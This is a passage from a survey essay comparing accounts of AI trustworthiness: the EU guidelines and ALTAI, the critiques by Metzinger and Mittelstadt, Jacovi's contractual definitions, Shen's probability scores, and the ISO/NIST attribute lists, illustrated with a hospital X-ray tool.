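# Trustworthiness as a composite property of AI systems, and whether it can identify a system

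## Trustworthiness as respect for shared principles: Floridi and the EU guidelines

The philosopher Luciano Floridi's May 2019 commentary, *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI*, ties the trustworthiness of AI to an agreement that a society reaches before anyone builds the systems. Floridi wanted the public to deliberate about "what kind of AI should be developed, for what purpose, for whom", and about the ethical priorities it should follow. A system is then trustworthy if it conforms to that agreement. He rejected trial and error as a substitute because developers would in effect be beta-testing AI on people and the environment.

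The attraction of this view is clearest when a system already works well. Suppose that a hospital has an X-ray tool, software that reads images and flags possible disease, and that the tool is extremely accurate. The hospital could use its scores to decide which images a radiologist reads first, or it could sell them to an insurer. The tool is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy can't settle whether the second use is acceptable. The patient can't settle this by bargaining either, because she did not choose the tool, cannot inspect it, and may not know that it exists. A prior public agreement gives her a standard that neither the vendor nor the hospital wrote for its own convenience. It also clarifies how trust differs from reliance. Someone who relies on the tool expects only that it will work, and the agreed principles specify what more she may demand.

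### From three conditions down to one question

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) are an attempt to write down such an agreement. In June 2018, the Commission appointed a High-Level Expert Group of 52 members from universities, civil society and industry. The group published a draft that December, received more than 500 comments on it, and presented the final text on 8 April 2019.

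At the top are three conditions. Trustworthy AI is lawful, ethical and robust, and robustness covers the social setting of a system as well as its technology. The ethical condition rests on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system reaches its results. Below the principles come seven requirements:

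1. human agency and oversight: people can still make their own informed decisions, and someone supervises the system
2. technical robustness and safety: the system is accurate, withstands attacks and has a fallback for when something fails
3. privacy and data governance: the organisation protects personal data and controls who can see them
4. transparency: people know that they are dealing with an AI system, and can trace and understand its results
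5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: the system avoids unfair bias, and people with disabilities can use it
6. societal and environmental well-being: the benefits reach society at large and future generations, without damage to the environment
7. accountability: somebody answers for the results, and people whom the system harms can obtain redress

The levels were never watertight. Floridi prints the seven requirements in his commentary under a caption that calls them principles.

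In July 2020 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published the lowest level, the *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a questionnaire that an organisation fills in about its own system. The group had piloted an earlier version in the second half of 2019 and held fifty in-depth interviews with companies. The group recommends that designers, data scientists, lawyers, managers, procurement officers and front-line staff answer the questions together, after a separate assessment of the system's effects on fundamental rights.

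The group derives the first requirement, human agency and oversight, from respect for human autonomy. AI systems should support people's own decisions, and people should be able to oversee the systems. One question under this requirement is "Could the AI system affect human autonomy by generating over-reliance by end-users?" A follow-up question is whether the organisation has procedures to prevent over-reliance. The end-user of the X-ray tool is the radiologist, so the hospital has to ask whether, when the tool marks an image as clear, she still examines it as carefully as she would have without the tool.

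The hospital could try to answer that question by mixing in old images of confirmed disease that the tool misses, and comparing how many of them radiologists catch with the tool on and off. If they catch fewer with it on, the hospital needs a remedy, such as having radiologists write down their own reading before they see the tool's.

The questions on technical robustness are closer to ordinary engineering. In a note to its questions on accuracy, the group warns that accuracy may be the wrong measure for some applications, and suggests monitoring false positives and false negatives. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 images, 10 of which show a tumour, a tool that marks every image as clear is 99% accurate but misses every patient who is ill. The group also asks about results with a low confidence score, meaning outputs that the system rates as uncertain. Somebody in the hospital has to decide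 who reads the images with uncertain results and how soon.

The list contains no thresholds, however. There are five main questions on accuracy. One concerns the harm that low accuracy could do, and the other four concern the quality of the data, monitoring, the assumptions behind the training, and what the organisation tells users. An organisation could answer all five without stating how accurate its system is. (Alon Jacovi and colleagues later reused the requirements as contracts, explicit commitments about behaviour to which a figure can belong.)

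### Floridi's case for ethics before legislation

Floridi discloses in the commentary that he was a member of the expert group and that he received research grants from the EU and from Google Europe, which also had a seat in the group. He is therefore defending the guidelines as a participant, though his arguments can be judged on their own.

Floridi's main argument starts from the difference between obeying the law and acting well. The law may allow a hospital to leave a medical decision entirely to an algorithm, without supervision or explanation, even though there may be ethical reasons not to. There may also be ethical reasons for a heating company to design its algorithm for low environmental impact, even if the law doesn't require it. Floridi uses the term "soft ethics" for what an organisation ought to do beyond complying with the law. Ethics can also guide how people interpret existing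 laws, such as the EU's data protection regulation, and help shape new ones where legislators have not yet acted, as with facial recognition. He adds that regulating too early may produce rules that are too prescriptive or that stifle useful innovation, whereas ethical expectations can be both flexible and demanding.

Floridi then responds to critics of the guidelines. Some called them weak because nobody enforces them. He grants that AI needs both law and ethics, and replies that the guidelines presuppose EU law and will inform later legislation. Others called them too general. His reply to this is less substantial. He says that publication was a first step and that a pilot project would follow that summer. He agrees with the critics who found the guidelines unoriginal, and writes that after more than half a century of debate, originality would have been astonishing and perhaps a bit concerning.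 Other critics held that Europe could not lead in ethical AI without first leading in AI. Floridi considers "innovate first, fix later" a costly mistake that could provoke a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops.

By 2019 there were more than 70 frameworks and lists of principles for AI. Floridi feared a "supermarket of principles and values", in which companies and governments choose whichever ethics best justifies what they already do. In his view, a single authoritative text would remove that choice and serve as a benchmark for what counts as trustworthy AI.

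This is a good argument for having one text. It is less clear that the EU text stopped companies from picking the principles that suit them. The expert group lets organisations use the elements of ALTAI that are relevant to their system, or add others, as they see fit. It also does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list complies with the seven requirements. If everyone accepts this text, a company can no longer choose among 70 documents, but it still has a good deal of choice within this one.

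The principles owe much to Floridi's earlier work. In 2018 the AI4People group, which he led, proposed five: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy, justice and explicability. The first four come from medical ethics. In 2019 Floridi and Josh Cowls defended the same five as a synthesis of the many existing lists. Floridi reports that AI4People's research informed the EU guidelines, and four of the five principles have close counterparts there. The EU's four principles omit beneficence, the principle that AI should do good, which is odd for a view that begins by asking what AI is for. The guidelines' more specific requirement of societal and environmental well-being partly covers it.

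In 2020 Floridi, Cowls and two co-authors published seven factors for designing "AI for social good", which are closer to design instructions. The first, for example, is that developers should name critical requirements that a test could show to be unmet, and deploy the system in gradually wider settings while they test. In 2022 Floridi and colleagues published capAI, a method for checking AI systems against the EU's draft AI Act by examining what an organisation does at each stage from design to retirement. Over four years Floridi went from naming principles to auditing processes, and an auditor of processes mostly examines what people do.

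### Capabilities of the system and duties of the organisation

That shift exposes a difficulty with the seven requirements, which is that some apply to the system and others to the people around it. For the X-ray tool, they divide roughly as follows.

| Requirement | What the tool must be able to do | What the developer or hospital must do |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Stop safely on command | Train the people who oversee it; guard against over-reliance |
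| Technical robustness and safety | Detect disease accurately, also on unfamiliar images; withstand attacks | Monitor errors; prepare a fallback plan |
| Privacy and data governance | Resist attempts to recover patients' data from the model | Limit and log access to the data |
| Transparency | Record which data and which model led to a result | Tell staff about error rates and limitations |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Perform comparably for different groups of patients | Choose a definition of fairness; consult the people affected |
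| Societal and environmental well-being | Run on little energy | Consult workers; assess wider effects |
| Accountability | Keep records that an auditor can use | Admit outside auditors; correct wrong decisions |

Most rows have a real entry in both columns, but the entries for accountability are mostly in the right-hand column. ALTAI has eight main questions on accountability. Seven begin with "Did you" and concern measures such as risk training, a review board, or a channel for outsiders to report problems. The eighth is whether mechanisms for redress are in place.

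A common definition treats trustworthiness as one property made up of several capabilities of the system, such as accuracy, fairness and robustness. Redress is the hardest case for it. In its glossary, the expert group describes redress by design as a way to detect and rectify "the wrong decisions taken by a perfectly functioning system". Improving the system can't remedy such decisions, because it already functions perfectly. Suppose two hospitals use identical copies of the X-ray tool, and it misses a patient's tumour at each. The patient at the first hospital can demand a second reading and an explanation, while the other patient's letter goes unanswered. Only the first hospital meets the requirement, although the software has the same capabilities at both.

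Turning the duty back into a capability works for auditability, which the group defines as the ability of a system to undergo assessment. A system with good logs has that ability even if no auditor ever comes. The approach works much less well for redress, because an appeal button is useless unless a person with authority reads the appeals.

This leaves two ways to repair the definition. The first is to say that trustworthiness belongs to the system together with the organisation that runs it. The expert group seems to favour this. It writes that people should be able to trust that the "design, development and use" of AI systems are lawful, ethical and robust, and all three are things that people do. But the trustworthiness of the X-ray tool would then change if the hospital closed its complaints office, even if the software stayed the same. The second way is to keep only the left-hand column.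 Trustworthiness is then a composite property of the system, made of capabilities, but it is narrower than what the EU guidelines describe and leaves out something they offer the patient with the missed tumour.

The choice also affects whether trustworthiness can tell one system from another, such as a tool before an update and the tool after it. It can do so only if we adopt the second repair or count the hospital as part of the system. ALTAI is of little help here. The group asks whether an organisation has a mechanism for deciding when changes to a system merit a new review of its robustness and safety, but leaves the criterion to the organisation.

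In its response to the draft guidelines, *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*, AlgorithmWatch asked the group to clarify whether the AI, the people behind it, or both should be trustworthy.

### Metzinger: nonsense, and a way to buy time

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at Mainz and another member of the expert group, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He wrote this in a newspaper op-ed of April 2019, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary* excerpts. He also argued that good, robust AI would make the unethical behaviour of an untrustworthy corporation or government more effective.

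The first part is fairly easy to answer. Engineers have long used the word in a sense that involves no good will, and the expert group borrows that sense when it defines dependability as the ability to deliver services "that can justifiably be trusted". A machine can have that ability. The argument about consequences is harder to answer. A defender can point out that robustness is only one of the three conditions, so a robust system that serves unethical ends fails the ethical condition and does not count as trustworthy AI. This is correct, but the corporation's conduct is what fails that condition, so the defender concedes much of Metzinger's point about where trustworthiness lies.

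Metzinger's better-known charge is "ethics washing", which he described to university leaders, as Times Higher Education reported, as organising ethical debates "in order to delay, postpone, avoid" regulation. In AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, Ursula Pachl, a fellow member of the group, recounts that the head of the industry association Digitaleurope made sure the term "red lines", for uses of AI that should be off limits, was removed from the text. A section on long-term risks, to which Metzinger had contributed, was removed too. The mathematician Olle Haggstrom (2019), who worked with Metzinger on passages for the guidelines, also says that their work is not in the final version. These accounts come from the losing side of a negotiation, and the head of Digitaleurope declined to comment, but they are consistent with one another and make it plausible that industry members softened the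 text.

The guidelines did not prevent regulation in Europe. Floridi had predicted that they would inform legislation, and in 2024, five years after the guidelines, the EU adopted the AI Act, a binding law that prohibits some uses of AI. The guidelines may still have delayed regulation, since nobody can say how soon a law would have come without them.

Metzinger's own view of the guidelines was also more mixed than his most quoted lines suggest. In the same op-ed he called them a compromise he was not proud of, but also the best in the world on the subject. A year later, in an article for Der Tagesspiegel, he and the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh criticised the Commission's next policy paper but praised it for keeping to the ideal of trustworthiness. In a 2021 interview with Forschung & Lehre, a German magazine on higher education, he called the basic European idea "goldrichtig" (exactly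 right), and by then his objection was to its execution.

### Mittelstadt: principles without a profession

Brent Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, raises a problem that would remain even if every member of the expert group had acted in good faith. The EU's four principles closely resemble those of medical ethics, and the resemblance lends them credibility. But the principles of medical ethics work, to the extent that they do, because of the institutions around them. Mittelstadt identifies four things that medicine has and AI development lacks:

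- a common aim, the patient's health, with a legal duty to put the patient's interests first
- a long professional history, from which detailed norms of good conduct have grown
- proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and licensing boards
- sanctions, including the loss of the right to practise

A software developer's employer owes its main duties to shareholders. The developer needs no licence, and a professional body can do little more than expel her.

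The third item bears most directly on how ALTAI is derived from the principles. Mittelstadt argues that wide agreement on a principle does not justify the norms and requirements people derive from it, because each step involves a new ethical choice that needs its own justification. In medical ethics, for example, respect for autonomy is above all something doctors owe to patients, but when ALTAI's question about over-reliance is applied in the hospital, the autonomy at stake is the radiologist's. That concern may be sensible, but a patient who endorsed the principle has not thereby endorsed changing whose autonomy it protects.

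The same problem is more obvious with fairness. The group asks organisations whether they considered other definitions before choosing theirs and whether they consulted the affected communities, but it does not choose a definition itself. Mittelstadt objects that agreement on a word like "fairness" hides disagreement about what fairness requires, and that developers are left to settle that disagreement as they see fit. Johann Laux and colleagues later challenged the EU's approach on who should settle it.

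He also cites evidence on whether written codes change behaviour. One study found that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large association of computing professionals, had little effect on the daily decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across professions found that codes had a discernible effect only where organisations built them into their culture and enforced them. This evidence counts against a voluntary questionnaire such as ALTAI, although none of it concerns ALTAI, which appeared a year later.

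The first of two replies comes from Mittelstadt himself: the principled approach could be called successful if AI ethics produced a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and data subjects. The AI Act partly meets this condition. It places enforceable duties on providers and users of high-risk systems, but it does not make a developer equivalent to a patient's doctor.

The second reply is that some AI systems are used in professions that already have the duties, norms and accountability Mittelstadt finds missing. The radiologist who uses the X-ray tool has a duty to her patient, professional norms to follow and a licence to lose. Principles therefore constrain the use of this tool more than the use of, say, a system that ranks job applicants. However, the engineers who trained the model do not share her duties, and she may have no way to tell whether they did their work well.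 Mittelstadt proposes to address that gap by licensing developers, beginning with those who build high-risk systems or systems for the public sector.

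## Trustworthiness as keeping explicit contracts: Jacovi and colleagues

A developer can lose her licence over a bad X-ray tool only if someone has specified what the tool was supposed to do. The philosopher Katherine Hawley's 2014 account of trust centres on commitments of this kind. She argues that a person trusts a colleague to do something if she thinks he is committed to doing it and relies on him to do it. She distrusts him if she thinks he is committed but doesn't rely on him. Where nobody has made a commitment, neither attitude is appropriate. Hawley imagines meeting an armed stranger in a lawless desert in the Wild West. The stranger has never promised to spare anyone's life, so shooting would show many vices but not untrustworthiness.

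Hawley understands commitments broadly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, they can be implicit, trivial or unwelcome, and some come with a role. The person who trusts need not be the one who received the promise. A parent can trust her daughter's friend to keep a promise to drive the daughter home from a party, and the X-ray patient can likewise trust the vendor to keep a promise it made to the hospital. On Hawley's account, someone who keeps her commitments is trustworthy whatever her motives, which makes the account easier to extend to machines than accounts that require good will.

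Tallant (2017), in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*, calls trusting someone to do a particular thing "contractual trust" and corrects Hawley's definitions. Suppose the hospital is sure that a vendor would keep its promises, but buys from a local company to support the local economy. Hawley's definition wrongly implies that the hospital distrusts the vendor, because the hospital recognises the vendor's commitment but does not rely on it. (Tallant's own example is a Christmas present.) Tallant therefore adds that distrust requires doubts about the other party's reliability, and that believing the other party would meet its commitment if asked is enough for trust.

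Neither account covers the X-ray tool itself, which has made no commitment. In this respect the tool is like a bookshelf, Hawley's example of something people merely rely on. The bookshelf has made no commitment to hold the books, and nobody blames it if it falls off the wall.

### From a promise to a capability

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, get around this by dividing the work between the developer and the model. The developer has the obligation, and the model needs only the capability to fulfil it. They hold that all trust in AI is trust in some contract, and that the contract must be explicit before anyone can usefully discuss the trust. Their definitions are as follows:

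1. An AI model is trustworthy to a contract C if it is capable of maintaining C.
2. A person trusts the model to C if she perceives it as trustworthy to C and accepts vulnerability to its actions. If she perceives no risk, she does not trust it.
3. Her trust is warranted if the model's trustworthiness causes it, which means that changing the model's capability to maintain C could change her trust. Otherwise it is unwarranted.
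4. She distrusts the model with respect to C if she perceives it as not trustworthy to C and therefore does not accept vulnerability. Her distrust is warranted if the model's lack of capability causes it.

A model can be trustworthy in this sense before it has any users. An expert with nothing at stake can check its capability, as a teacher grades students. Trustworthiness is also relative to a contract, so the same model can be trustworthy to one contract and not to another. Every contract includes a context, such as the kind of image the model will receive.

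The definition concerns capability, so one bad result doesn't show that a model is untrustworthy. A tool that is trustworthy to a contract to catch 90% of tumours may still miss a particular patient's. Jacovi and colleagues say that sociologists call a person trustworthy if she did not betray the trust, because chance interferes with what people are able and willing to do, as when someone catches a cold and can't keep her promise. An AI model has no intentions and, Jacovi and colleagues argue, has well-defined capabilities, so they can define its trustworthiness more strictly.

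In the definition of trust, risk means an event that the person considers undesirable and possible, but not certain. When a bank uses AI to score loan applications, the loan officer risks a default, while the applicant risks an undeserved refusal. On a trivial task nothing is at risk, so an experimenter who asks people whether they trust the model learns nothing about trust. Jacovi and colleagues went through seven text datasets from the ERASER benchmark and asked how much work each task would take a person and whether an error could hurt anyone. Trust was a meaningful question for only two or three of the datasets.

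Jacovi and colleagues say that people trust AI, rather than merely rely on it as they rely on a shelf, because people attribute intentions to AI. They reserve the word "reliance" for automation to which people attribute none. By this criterion, a patient who imagines the X-ray tool thinking about her case trusts it, while a radiologist who regards it as an instrument only relies on it. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, accepts the contracts but rejects the attribution, arguing that a program that always gives the same output for the same input is a tool, and that treating it as more than that can mislead people about when to trust it. This disagreement is about users' attitudes and does not affect the definition of trustworthiness.

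However, a focus on explicit contracts can miss unwritten commitments. The patient probably expects the hospital not to sell her scores to an insurer, even if nobody wrote that down. On Hawley's account, this may be a genuine commitment because it comes with the hospital's role. Jacovi and colleagues acknowledge that users assume contracts the developer never meant to keep, and they propose that developers state which contracts their models maintain. That would help the hospital more than the patient, because the hospital can read the list.

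### Testing whether trust is warranted

A well-funded project tends to produce both a good model and a polished interface. If a user trusts the model because of the interface, her trust is unwarranted, even if the model is excellent and never fails her. This standard is stricter than the usual aim in research on trust in AI. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) reports that researchers often link appropriate trust to a match between a system's perceived and actual performance. If a radiologist trusts an excellent tool because of its interface, her perception matches its performance only by coincidence, and she will go on trusting the tool after a bad update.

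Jacovi and colleagues suggest measuring how much people trust a model, changing the model's actual trustworthiness, and then measuring their trust again. The experimenter can change the trustworthiness by handicapping the model, improving it, or replacing it with an oracle that is always right. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of that trust was warranted.

The hospital could run this test on archived images, keeping the interface the same but using a version of the tool that catches 80% of tumours instead of 90%. If 10 images in every 1,000 show a tumour, this version will miss one more of them than the original, and the radiologist may not find out about it. Her trust will probably be the same after a week, but this would mostly show that she had no opportunity to notice the change. To give her that opportunity, the hospital would have to use an archive in which far more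 images contain tumours, or show her the results of new tests.

A yes-or-no reading of the definition is also too easy to satisfy. Almost anyone would stop trusting a tool that reported a tumour in every image, so almost all trust would count as warranted. Measuring how much trust falls after a realistic loss of capability is more informative. Jacovi and colleagues concede that methods for evaluating warranted trust are underdeveloped, and cite an experiment in which even data scientists developed unwarranted trust.

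Warranted trust can come from how a model reasons or from how it behaves. Trust is intrinsic when the user understands how the model actually reaches its results and that process matches her existing idea of good reasoning. The radiologist might gain intrinsic trust by learning that the tool reacts to a shadow in the lung and ignores the label in the corner of the image. The patient can't gain it this way, however simple the explanation, if she doesn't know what counts as a good reason to suspect a tumour.

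Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, which people know through expert opinion, data from actual use, or test sets. Jacovi and colleagues call it "trust in the evaluation scheme", since passing a test is good evidence only if a model that can't maintain the contract would fail. The test data must therefore be correct and representative, conditions must stay roughly the same after the test, and the chosen measure must measure what the contract requires. Shen gives a medical example of a problem with the data, in which developers tested early models on data from hospital A and wrongly concluded that they would perform well at hospital B. The patient may have no evidence except her radiologist's high opinion of the tool. She then has to decide whether the radiologist deserves trust, and Jacovi and colleagues leave that question, like the question of trust in the developer, to theories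 of trust between people.

Jacovi and colleagues consider explanations uniquely suited to producing intrinsic trust, but Shen disputes that anyone needs intrinsic trust. Shen argues that a person who can run a model at will, on any data and task, can evaluate it without looking inside. If the model is complex, Shen adds, she has to run it anyway, just as medicine requires trials of a drug even when its mechanism looks promising. Shen concedes that such testing can take enormous effort, and that looking inside a model works better when contracts are vague. The second concession is important because many of the EU requirements are vague until someone attaches a number to them.

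### A useful classifier that is right half of the time

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* describes a model that performs no better than chance overall but still deserves some trust. Suppose a credit-scoring model predicts whether each of 2,000 applicants will repay, with 1,000 applicants in each of two groups. It predicts correctly for 900 applicants in group A and 100 in group B. Its overall accuracy is therefore 50%, no better than tossing a coin.

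A loan officer who knows only the overall figure has no reason to accept any particular prediction. Once an explanation reveals the pattern, she can accept the predictions for group A and, since only two predictions are possible, reverse those for group B. She will then judge 90% of all applicants correctly. Jacovi and colleagues describe the case without figures. They conclude that trusting a model to be correct means trusting that the user has available the patterns that separate its correct answers from its incorrect ones.

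The model's accuracy hasn't changed, and it still can't keep a contract for 90% accuracy overall. It could always keep one for 90% accuracy in group A, but nobody could make use of that until someone found the pattern. Jacovi and colleagues also hold that explanations can increase a model's trustworthiness, because a model that obscures these signals fails to keep some contracts. This is plausible if transparency is one of the contracts. It also means that two copies of the same model can differ in trustworthiness if only one comes with an explanation, so anyone assessing a system must decide whether the explanation is part of it.

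The loan officer benefits from the pattern more reliably than the applicants do. If her bank automates its decisions and ignores the explanation, it will misjudge nine out of ten people in group B, even though everyone could have predicted the errors.

### From the EU requirements to contracts

Jacovi and colleagues treat the seven EU requirements as a guide to which contracts are useful. They break each requirement into factors, and match the factors with documents in which a developer could report on them and with technical methods for explaining or analysing a model. The documents include model cards, which report how well a model performs, and factsheets, in which a supplier declares the properties of an AI service. A few of the factors give an impression of the result:

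| Factor in the EU guidelines | Document | Technical method |
|---|---|---|
| Resilience to attack | Factsheet | Attacking the model with deceptive inputs, and defending it |
| High accuracy | Model card | None |
| Avoiding unfair bias | Fairness checklist | Altering the data to remove bias |
| Redress | Fairness checklist | None |
| Fallback plan and general safety | None | None |

Jacovi and colleagues also found no document or method for accessibility, or for making clear to people that a system is not human. For redress, they found only a checklist that the developer fills in, as expected for a duty that falls mainly on people.

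The matching doesn't produce finished contracts, because someone still has to choose the figures that the expert group left out of its questionnaire. For the X-ray tool, two contracts might read:

- Detection: on chest X-rays of adults from the hospital's own scanners, the tool flags at least 90% of the images in which doctors later confirm a tumour, and at most 10% of the others.
- Fairness: on the same images, the share of confirmed tumours that the tool flags differs by no more than five percentage points between women and men.

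The detection contract lets the hospital calculate in advance what performance to expect. If 10 of 1,000 images show a tumour, a tool that only just keeps the contract flags 9 of those 10 and 99 of the other 990. Radiologists will look at 108 flagged images, 12 for every tumour among them, and one tumour will be among the unflagged images.

The fairness contract is just as explicit but much harder to check. To measure the difference in detection rates between women and men to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, the hospital needs about 280 confirmed tumours in each group. At one tumour per 100 images, that is 28,000 images from each group. The contract also leaves out false alarms, which could be more common in one of the groups. Jacovi and colleagues point out that no single formal measure captures everything people mean by fairness.

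### Which contracts a system has to keep

In *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ferrario (2025) uses "maintain accuracy above 90%" as a deliberately simple example of a contract. When tumours are rare, an X-ray tool that marks every image as clear would keep this contract. More elaborate contracts can have similar gaps. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) presents a method for specifying AI agents that carry out business tasks, in which a contract has five parts: the context, the permitted inputs, the acceptable outcomes, a procedure for reaching a verdict, and limits. The acceptable outcomes can include passing a case on to someone else. That is sensible for the X-ray tool, but a tool that refers every image to the radiologist will keep the contract unless it also caps the share of referrals.

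Vendors also have a reason to promise little, since a vendor that guarantees only that its tool returns a result within ten seconds will seldom break its word. In *How to be trustworthy*, Hawley (2019) argues that trustworthiness, considered narrowly, typically directs people away from new commitments, and that this significantly disadvantages them and others. When a company avoids commitments, the harm may fall mainly on others.

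Harmful contracts are a more serious problem than trivial ones. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a chapter on autonomous weapons, starts from the premise that trust in military AI rests on explicit contracts, which lawyers can scrutinise after an incident. This is an advantage, since investigators can compare what the weapon did with what its makers promised. But a weapon that dependably fires at everyone in a given area is trustworthy to a contract to do that. Even between people, keeping a commitment can betray someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts an example from the philosopher Andrew Kirton, in which an enlisted sailor struggling in the water trusts his rescuers to ignore their duty to save the officers first, and feels betrayed when they follow it.

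A defender of the contractual view can reply by explaining where contracts come from. For Jacovi and colleagues, they depend on the context and can draw on outside guidelines such as the EU's. In Ferrario's more detailed account, research groups, companies or supranational bodies identify principles that technology should uphold, and designers translate these into capabilities and contracts. How much of each capability a system needs depends on its use. For example, explanations are critical in intensive care but matter little for a spam filter.

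This reply deals with the examples. No sensible reading of the EU guidelines would let a hospital accept a tool that never finds a tumour, or an army accept the indiscriminate weapon as lawful and ethical. But it is the guidelines that exclude these systems, not the theory of contracts. The theory explains what it is to keep a commitment, and it depends on some other source for which commitments are worth making. It therefore faces Mittelstadt's problem, that each step from a principle to a requirement is a new ethical choice. According to Ferrario, designers typically specify the contracts, and they may also gain from easy ones. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, describes trustworthiness as "a contested concept shaped by those with the power to define it".

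The contractual view is most defensible if its supporters claim only that "trustworthy to C" describes a system precisely, and leave open whether the contract C is any good. On this reading, a vendor who calls a tool trustworthy without naming the contracts makes an incomplete statement, like someone who says that a town is 40 kilometres away without saying from where.

### Scoring the chance that a model keeps a contract

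Nobody can observe directly whether a model is capable of maintaining a contract. Shen therefore proposes a contractual trustworthiness score, which is the probability that the model will succeed on the contract, given the available evidence. To make this exact, Shen divides a contract into a data distribution (which images the tool will see), one or more tasks (what to measure on them), and a function S that equals 1 if the results are good enough and 0 if they are not. The score is then

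P(S = 1 | B),

where B stands for "behaviour certificates". Each certificate is a piece of evidence together with a conclusion about the model's behaviour. For example, if an analysis reveals that an image classifier recognises chocolate sauce by the spoon next to it, one may conclude that it will mislabel pictures of spoons without sauce.

The score can be calculated with ordinary statistics when there is plenty of data from the setting the contract covers. Suppose the hospital tests the X-ray tool on 100 of its own images with confirmed tumours, and the tool flags 94. If every detection rate seemed equally likely before the test, the probability that the true rate is at least 90% is about 0.89. If the tool had flagged 940 out of 1,000, the probability would be above 0.999.

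When the only data come from another hospital, the score depends on a judgment of how similar the two hospitals are, and reasonable people may disagree about that. Shen accepts this and calls the score a subjective likelihood. Shen also describes a user who shares the developer's confidence that a product is accurate but is less confident that it is fair. The user can't reduce how much the product does on its own, so she decides not to use it.

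The score's name is somewhat misleading, because it measures someone's confidence in the tool's trustworthiness. If the hospital tests the tool on another 900 images, the score may rise from 0.89 to 0.999 even though the tool hasn't changed. Two hospitals with identical copies can also have different scores because one has tested more, so comparing scores can't show whether two systems are the same.

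Shen expects complex applications to need many narrow contracts. People would weigh all the scores together with the risks and possible consequences to decide how much a human should be involved, and Shen offers no formula for this. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) shows that simply multiplying probabilities can give badly wrong results. In its framework, an AI agent satisfies the strict part of a contract if, with at least a stated probability, it breaks none of the strict rules during a session. In an experiment with 18,000 missions, pairs of agents worked on the same missions, one handing over to the other. When both agents were copies of one language model, both failed on 90% of the missions on which either failed.

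Suppose the hospital checks the X-ray tool by running a second copy on a slightly different version of each image, and each copy misses 10% of tumours. Both would miss 1% of tumours if their errors were independent, but about 9.5% if their errors overlapped as much as the language models' errors did. In the second case, the extra copy would be almost useless as a check. The errors of X-ray tools may overlap less or more than that. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that replacing the second agent with a different model significantly reduced the overlap, but also choosing a different vendor made no significant further difference.

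## Trustworthiness as a list of measurable attributes: standards bodies and engineers

A hospital buying an X-ray machine checks whether it meets a published electrical safety standard. A technical committee has written the standard, and a laboratory can test the machine against it. Standards bodies and engineers want to treat the trustworthiness of AI in much the same way. They see it as a quality of a product, and think an engineer can divide it into attributes, measure each one and compare the results with what people require.

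### An ability to meet expectations

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, write international technical standards. Their vocabulary *Trustworthiness* (TS 5723, 2022) defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". TR 24028, their 2020 overview of trustworthiness in AI, gives the same definition. The vocabulary applies to information technology in general, so it covers a payroll program as well as the X-ray tool.

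The definition uses expectations where Jacovi and colleagues use contracts, so the patient's expectation that the hospital won't sell her scores counts even if nobody has written it down. But the definition has no rule for resolving conflicts between stakeholders. Patients want the tool to miss as few tumours as possible, radiologists want few false alarms, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. The expectations also don't have to be reasonable. If patients have learned to expect little from their local hospital, a mediocre tool will easily meet their expectations.

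In a note, ISO/IEC list fifteen example characteristics, including accuracy, privacy, reliability, robustness, safety and transparency. Which of them matter depends on the context and the product. Fairness is not among the fifteen, but the list is open, so a hospital can add it. Under this definition, though, bias makes a tool less trustworthy only if stakeholders expect the tool to be fair.

ISO and IEC took most of the definitions of these characteristics from older standards, but they made substantive changes to the definitions of safety and robustness. The source for safety defined it as an expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment, whereas the vocabulary defines it as a property of the system itself. The source for robustness required a system to maintain its performance under "any" circumstances. The vocabulary requires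 this only under "a variety of" circumstances, which a real product can achieve.

Some of the borrowed definitions fit AI poorly. Accuracy, for example, is defined as the closeness of results to the true values. This works for a tool that estimates the diameter of a tumour, since 19 millimetres is close to a true value of 20, but not for a tool that only marks images as clear or suspicious, since each label is either right or wrong.

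The treatment of accountability is more successful. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* had left it unclear whether accountability belongs to the system or to the people around it. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, an online comparison of ISO definitions, includes TR 24028's definition of accountability as a property that ensures people can trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. A system with good logs can have this property. The 2022 vocabulary keeps this sense for systems and adds one for governance, in which an organisation must account for its activities and accept responsibility for them. The patient with the missed tumour needs both kinds of accountability.

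### NIST's seven characteristics

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, in 2023. One chapter, NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI systems:

1. valid and reliable: the system meets the requirements of its intended use, and goes on doing so
2. safe: it does not endanger people, property or the environment under defined conditions
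3. secure and resilient: it withstands attacks and unexpected events, or recovers from them
4. accountable and transparent: people can get information about the system, and someone answers for its results
5. explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached a result and what the result means
6. privacy-enhanced: it protects people from intrusion and gives them some control over their data
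7. fair, with harmful bias managed

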